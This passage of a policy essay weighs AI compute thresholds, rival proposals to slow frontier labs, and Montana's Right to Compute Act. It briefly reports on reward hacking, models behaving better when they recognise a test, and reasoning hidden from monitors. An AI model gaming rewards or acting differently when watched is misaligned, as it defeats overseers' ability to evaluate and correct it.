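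Sacks and McCandlish may both be right, because Sacks was describing the largest models and McCandlish was describing most of one company's models, without addressing its biggest. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figures include training after the main run. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26, and guessed that Opus 5.5 did too.

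If so, two models of similar ability could fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a less efficient rival needs 2 × 10^26 to match it, a law set at 10^26 covers only the rival's model and so rewards the company whose methods are advancing fastest. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover both, but it would also cover a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and is now far behind. A Claude model that took "considerably less" than 10^26 might even have used less compute than Llama did, in which case any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover Llama.

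This is the strongest evidence yet for the measurement claim, and it matters most for laws with a threshold of 10^26. SB 53 requires release reports only for models above that amount. If Anthropic has trained at least one such model, it remains a covered developer and must publish a safety framework, but the law doesn't require it to publish reports for its smaller models. Anthropic publishes those reports anyway, but another developer might not.

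Bills in Congress have the same weakness. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make the Energy Department test any model above 10^26 operations before release. Officials could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. A separate federal proposal, which *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* praises, combines a threshold of roughly 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in revenue. A company with enough revenue to qualify could still fall outside that bill because it trained its models efficiently.

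Developers could settle much of the dispute by publishing each major 2026 model's total training compute, its score on a common set of tests, and the compute that went into any other model it learned from. They would have to count compute the same way, including for failed runs and synthetic data. The figures would show how much compute varies among equally capable models. Checking Sacks's claim about start-ups instead requires counting the companies that train models above 10^25 FLOP and how many of those earn $500 million or spend $1 billion. Not all of this information has to be public. The European Act already requires developers to notify the Commission when a model for the European market passes 10^25 FLOP, so officials in Brussels should know part of the answer.

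backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion, that smaller training runs are bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring chips. One such proposal, called Plan A, assumed that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. How bad the news is depends on the size of cluster that inspectors can watch. At the useful speed assumed earlier, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 8,000 H100s six months, so an agreement that monitored only sites with more than 10,000 chips would miss it. But the 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty lets people keep unmonitored would need about 250 years.

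### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball had been one of the sharpest critics of compute thresholds. A year before the leak, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed dropping the compute threshold and regulating large developers as companies. A law would apply to any firm that spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, and their risky products also change faster than statutes do.

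Part of their case is about how to count compute. They ask whether compute wasted on a failed training run should count, and what happens if a model goes on learning after its release. In their hardest example, a large model covered by the law discovers a much more efficient design, which the developer uses to train a second model that stays below the threshold. A law could cover the second model because of where its design came from, but officials would then have to decide how much of the discovery was due to the first model and how much to human researchers. States might answer such questions differently, so that the same model was covered in California but not in New York.

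They also argue that some of the danger lies outside any single model. For instance, a company has to guard its algorithmic secrets and watch for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. Rules for the company as a whole could address these risks directly. Only five to ten American firms were at the frontier when they wrote, so a regulator could know each of them well.

Under such a law, the number of operations has no legal effect, so the claim that the threshold bans mathematics fails. The competition claim mostly fails too, because a start-up is exempt until it spends as much as a very large company. The obvious weakness is that a small company could build something dangerous cheaply. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 was cheap, but the company certainly spent much more on staff, experiments and chips. A spending test includes all of those, which makes it harder to avoid than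 a test of one run. It would still miss a small team that copied a large model through distillation, and accountants would have to decide which engineers were doing AI research.

Anthropic's framework combines this approach with a compute threshold. Almost any company that spends $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI will train a model above 10^25 FLOP, so in practice spending determines which companies are covered. The compute threshold mainly excludes rich companies that use AI without training large models. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore matters less to start-ups than Sacks suggests, and chiefly affects how many of a large developer's models the law covers.

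Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author, was nonetheless among the harshest critics of the leaked bill, which he called "astonishingly bad".

### A limit on perplexity

A threshold identifies which companies the government should watch, but it doesn't slow them down. In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Sacks replied "go ahead". He argued that if the two companies thought their unreleased models were too dangerous, they could stop by themselves, and that demanding new laws as a condition would look like an attempt at regulatory capture, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He had a point about the companies' sincerity. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor that cares less about safety, so most later proposals would bind several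 companies at once.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that laboratories agree on a common limit based on how well a model predicts text. He wanted to guard against AI systems improving their own successors without anyone monitoring the process. Researchers measure prediction with a quantity called *loss*, or with *perplexity*, which expresses the same thing in a more intuitive form:

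loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

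Lower perplexity is better, so Pachocki's limit works as a floor. A developer could monitor perplexity during the main training run and stop when it falls to the agreed value. The proposal limits a measured result and leaves the number of operations unrestricted. This answers one of the main objections to MIRI's cap, that better algorithms produce a stronger model every year from the same compute. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given perplexity, the developer reaches the floor with half the compute and has to stop there.

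Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that the limit would be in the wrong place. Reinforcement learning after the main training run can greatly raise a model's abilities without changing the loss from that run. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

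| OpenAI model | Loss in the main training run | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A gradually lowered limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the much more capable o3. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Those scores are Anthropic's own, but the loss figures in the table came from the company that proposed the limit, so the evidence is hard to dismiss.

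Kaplan also feared that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score by any means. He noted that Anthropic's larger recent models do slightly better than its smaller ones on an automated measure of misalignment (2.67 for Fable 5.2 and 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, where lower is better). This is weaker evidence because models, as he acknowledged, increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good score may partly reflect models behaving better when they know they are being tested.

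This limit would also be hard to apply in practice. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Laboratories would need a common test text, and probably a measure of loss per character, because a model that splits words into more tokens can predict each one more easily. A developer could also cheat by making its model look worse than it is. It could leave prose like the test text out of the training data and train heavily on computer code instead.

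The proposed floor on perplexity might help to keep models' reasoning readable even if it did little to limit their abilities, a merit that Kaplan's table doesn't address. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and people can read those steps for signs of trouble. Kaplan conceded that a model with stronger basic training can do more of its reasoning internally, where no reader can follow it. His answer is to strengthen the systems that monitor models as the models grow, along with direct tests of ability, auditors inside the companies and a delay before a new model helps to build the next one.

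### A cap on research computing

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed in November that companies make audited disclosures and use no more than 15% of their computing for capabilities R&D, which is work to make models more capable, as distinct from safety work or serving customers. The cap would limit the share of computing used for this purpose, but not how many chips a company owns or how large a single training run may be.

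For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the cap would leave 150,000 for such research. At the useful speed assumed earlier, they would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 19 days. A company with a tenth of the chips would need more than six months. The cap would therefore slow both companies but preserve the larger one's advantage, and either could raise its allowance by buying more chips. The proposal is hardest to defend in the case of a young laboratory with few customers. With 1,000 chips and no exemption, it could use only 150 for research, its main work, while a company with a popular chatbot could count its customers' traffic towards a large research budget. The competition claim is therefore a serious objection to this proposal, and an exemption for small firms would be the natural remedy.

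Auditors would need more than an inventory of chips, because the same chip can answer customers' questions and test new training methods. Some jobs would be hard to classify even with full records. A model writing code for Anthropic's researchers uses chips the same way as one writing code for a paying customer, and generating text to train the model's successor also looks like ordinary use. The cap would have little effect unless the rules counted both as research. Companies don't normally publish how they divide their chips, so it's hard to say how sharp a cut 15% would be, and the disclosures might be useful even if nobody agreed on the cap.

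This approach comes closer than a compute threshold to controlling what scientists work on, because someone must decide which experiments count as capabilities research. But scientists could still think and publish, and better algorithms would get more out of the permitted chips every year. Research on algorithms often needs few chips, as Scher's estimate for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests, so the cap would probably restrict large training runs and experiments more than new ideas.

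### A waiting period

Amodei set out his own principles on 30 November. Under the most original one, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that surpasses its earlier ones before using that model for research aimed at more powerful AI, according to Inc. Russia. Safety research can continue during the wait. Anthropic is adopting the rule as an experiment, and Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* reports that Amodei expects the wait might lengthen as models improve.

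He also postponed the main training run for Anthropic's next generation of models from November to January to improve security and control over the models' behavior. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the results were unsatisfactory. Smaller research projects continued. He estimated that leading American companies are only a few months apart and that Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind. On that estimate, a six-week delay uses up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic was now doing roughly what Sacks had told it to do in September, though Amodei also asked for laws requiring risk assessments and stronger outside audits of everyone.

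The 14-day rule delays research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, they get as much done in two weeks with the old one as they would in 11.7 days with the new one, so the company loses 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, the company loses seven days. The delay is negligible while AI contributes little to research and grows as models take over more of the work, which is when a pause to examine them would be most useful.

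None of the six claims in the slogan is a strong objection to a two-week wait that a company imposes on itself, because the wait does not restrict chips, the amount of arithmetic or publication. A wait required by law would raise harder questions about enforcement. An inspector would have to know when training had ended, whether the model surpassed its predecessors and what employees were using it for. Distinguishing safety research from capabilities research would cause the same difficulty as in MIRI's treaty. A developer could also release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them was a new model.

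Whether 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly one generation follows another. If each takes a year to build, a 14-day wait is a short safety check. If AI systems cut that to a month, the wait would take up nearly half of each cycle, and the engineers might still need longer to understand what they had built.

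## State "right to compute" laws

In April 2025 Montana wrote the objection to compute limits into law with the *Right to Compute Act* (Senate Bill 212), which limits what state and local officials may do to people who own or use computers. Legislators wrote in the preamble that governments "increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" on private computing, and that some technology leaders think powerful computing could endanger public health and safety.

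### The wording of Montana's act

The act starts from the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) adds that these embody "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools". The property right corresponds to the hardware claim, and the free expression right corresponds to the speech claim. But a statute can't change what a constitution means, so Montana's judges may accept or reject this finding.

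Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines "computational resources" very broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and any other tool, digital or analog, that helps people compute or store information. Read literally, that covers a slide rule and a paper notebook as well as a data centre with 100,000 chips. Because the definition includes algorithms, a state rule against using a particular training method would face the same legal test as a limit on chips.

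Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any government action that restricts private ownership or use of computing resources "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is essentially strict scrutiny, which courts wouldn't normally apply to a limit on hardware. The act therefore gives chip owners a protection that the First Amendment probably doesn't.

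The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
- dealing with deception and fraud;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
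- preventing or stopping nuisances from data centres, such as excessive noise.

Preventing an AI catastrophe isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive.

The test applies to restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and the meaning of that clause could be disputed in court. It could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the test covers only the restrictions that do. On the second reading, a company would first have to prove an infringement, which might be hard if its complaint concerned ordinary zoning.

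The act's one duty for AI users applies to organisations that let a "critical" AI system control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant. They must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. They can write the policy after the system is running, and the act sets no penalty for failing to write one. A system is critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act never defines. Legislators apparently dropped an earlier requirement for shutdown capabilities, though supporters at the Mackinac Center still described it as part of the law in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026).

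### From cryptocurrency mining to a model bill

The sponsor of the 2025 act, state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had also sponsored a 2023 Montana law that limited local governments' power to restrict cryptocurrency mining and barred utilities from charging miners discriminatory rates. Miners earn digital coins by using computers to perform enormous numbers of calculations. The 2025 act also protects nearly every other use of a computer.

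The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators to copy, adopted a model version in August 2025. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* repeats most of Montana's text but leaves out the duty for critical infrastructure. Critics quoted in Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to* call the bills in Ohio, New Hampshire, South Carolina and Virginia copies of ALEC's model. That is doubtful for Ohio, where legislators introduced the bill in July, a month before ALEC adopted its model. Like Montana's act, the Ohio bill includes an infrastructure duty and misnumbers an international standard as "4200" instead of 42001, so its drafters probably copied Montana directly.

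The proposed *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392) would apply to state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the General Assembly. The Reason Foundation, in *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025), supported the idea but thought the listed government interests were too broad. It warned that the deepfake exception could let officials punish an AI company for what a user did, and that hostile towns could use the nuisance exception to extract money from data centres already built. A House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026. The amendment removed the power to prevent nuisances, leaving only the power to remedy them, but didn't assign responsibility for deepfakes. The full House hadn't passed the bill by August.

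New Hampshire considered a constitutional amendment and an ordinary bill. The amendment would have bound future legislatures as well as officials. According to Plural Policy's *CACR 6* (2025), a House committee opposed it by 17 votes to 0, and the House rejected it in January 2026. The bill, HB 1124, added privacy to the rights behind the act. It also resolved an ambiguity in Montana's clause by forbidding officials to restrict computing "or otherwise infringe" people's rights. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records that the House passed the bill in March and that the Senate sent it for further study in May, which stopped it for the session. In contrast to the House vote, most public submissions opposed the bill, with 96 against and 11 in favour, according to Cornerstone's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

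South Carolina's bill was still in its first committee in March. None of the bills in these three states is known to have become law in 2026.

### What a state law can bind

Montana's act covers the state government, counties, cities and towns. It includes a provision that it doesn't override federal law, and under the US Constitution it couldn't. It therefore gives a Montana company no defence against the export controls on chips, an order like the one on Anthropic's models, or a federal law implementing MIRI's treaty.

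The act also does little to constrain the legislature. It defines government action to include "any law" and counts every branch of state government as a government entity, but a later legislature can repeal the act or make an exception to it. When two statutes conflict, courts generally follow the newer and more specific one. In practice, the act mainly restricts agencies and local governments, as Ohio's bill would do explicitly.

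### Two hypothetical rules

Suppose a Montana agency had the power to regulate AI and adopted two rules. One requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The other bans private clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep unmonitored.

| Part of the test | Report runs above 10^26 FLOP | Ban clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
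|---|---|---|
| Does it restrict owning or using computers? | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Is the interest of the highest order? | Probably | Only if the court accepts the danger |
| Is it the least restrictive means? | Probably | No |
| Is it demonstrably necessary? | Uncertain | No |
| Is it narrowly tailored? | Probably | No |

The test might not apply to the reporting rule, because the act covers only measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of computational resources, and a developer that must file a report can still train any model it likes. An opponent would answer that the act also lists a "condition" as a kind of government action. If developers had to file before training or face a fine, filing would look like a condition of using their own chips.

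If the test did apply, the agency could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and that requiring a report is about the least burdensome way to learn what developers are doing. The threshold would exempt hobbyists and nearly all universities, which can't afford such a run. The agency would have a harder time showing that the rule is necessary, because large developers already publish reports on models of this size under California's SB 53, and it would have to explain what a separate report to Montana added. A challenger could also cite Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which means the rule would miss many capable models.

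The reporting rule would probably survive, but a law like Montana's would require the agency to justify its threshold with evidence. Hooker found that existing thresholds lack such a justification, so the requirement would be an advantage even for people who favour thresholds.

The ban would fail in court. Even if the court accepted that the danger was real, the agency would have to prove that a seventeenth chip contributes to it. The ban also isn't the least restrictive option, because MIRI's draft lets people own larger clusters at monitored sites. It isn't narrowly tailored, since it would forbid a hospital to keep three eight-chip servers for analysing scans. Montana also couldn't show that the ban was necessary, because an owner could move the chips to Idaho and continue the same work. MIRI's limit makes sense only as part of an international agreement, which would come into force through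 federal law, and the act doesn't restrict that.

If the legislature itself passed either rule, the act would probably not stop it, however badly the rule did on the test.

### The dispute in Missoula

So far, debate over the act in Montana has mostly concerned zoning. In July 2026 Missoula County adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres, the first by any Montana county, according to MTPR's *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development* (2026). The county's lawyers advised that the act probably rules out a permanent local ban. Kidston reports in *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations* that officials think they can still regulate noise, backup power, water use and location.

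Missoula's city council went further in October, when it changed the zoning code to prohibit most data centres. CubCloud AI, a local company, sued on 4 November with lawyers from the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that litigates for property rights. CubCloud has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026). The company complies with the new code but says it can't expand. It argues that the city has no compelling interest and that the rule isn't narrowly tailored, Fairbanks (2026) reports in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*.

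CubCloud's argument about tailoring looks good, because if the city is worried about noise or water, it could limit those directly or exempt small sites. The city answers that the act doesn't let data-centre companies "locate wherever they please". A judge who agreed might hold that a zoning rule doesn't infringe anyone's right to own a computer, and never reach the question of tailoring. The case is before Judge Shane Vannatta, and no court is known to have ruled on the act yet.

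CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, told MTPR for *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026) that large data centres should be strictly regulated. He said the law should treat a small local business differently, just as nobody puts a neighbourhood grocery in the same category as Walmart. CubCloud, the plaintiff in this test of a right to compute, is therefore asking for a size threshold and doesn't oppose all limits on computing.

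### Arguments over the right

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, makes the supporters' case in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). He wants freedom to be the default, so that the government has to justify restrictions before people have to justify using computers. He says computers amplify human thought, as the abacus and the slide rule do, which is a milder form of the mathematics claim. Fraud and harassment would stay illegal, and he thinks laws against harmful conduct hold up better over time than technical limits on tools.

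He worries about measures such as British and Chinese controls on internet access and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but a state law couldn't have blocked any of these. He also says the order was modelled on the EU AI Act, which the European Union didn't adopt until 2024.

Barkley also expects the right to attract investment, because builders would know that a state wouldn't ban new chips or models merely for being powerful. That is plausible, although the act doesn't reduce local opposition to data centres, and Montana offers little evidence for it yet. Quantica is building a very large data centre near Broadview, but nothing public shows that it came because of the act. In Missoula County, the only proposal collapsed before the moratorium, when the site's property manager withdrew his support.

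Critics also object to the act's wording. It protects computing only for "lawful purposes", and the government decides what is lawful. If officials could avoid the act's test simply by making an activity illegal, the right would protect nothing. A court would probably reject that reading for this reason, and could instead ask whether the purpose was lawful apart from the challenged rule. Under that approach, forecasting the weather would remain a lawful purpose even if a county banned the computer used for it. But a legislature could still outlaw a purpose directly, for example by making it a crime to try to build a superintelligence.

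A more practical complaint is that the laws mainly benefit data-centre owners. Leslie Zellers is a lawyer with the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state limits on local power. She told the news outlet Prism, in the article that Truthout carried, that special interests were coordinating to stop any local regulation of AI. She argued that state legislators can't know enough about each community to overrule it, because they don't live with the effects. Supporters can point to CubCloud as proof that broad local rules hurt small firms too. They can also cite the nuisance exception, which lets towns act against real harm.

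The act has done little so far for ordinary computer users, since nobody in Missoula was trying to take their computers away, but it has already made a permanent ban on data centres harder to defend. Yellowstone County's commissioners have asked state legislators to clarify that counties keep their usual zoning powers, according to KTVQ's *Yellowstone County commissioners make move to gain more control over data*. The legislature meets again in January 2027, and by late 2026 its members had requested drafts of at least 50 bills on data centres.
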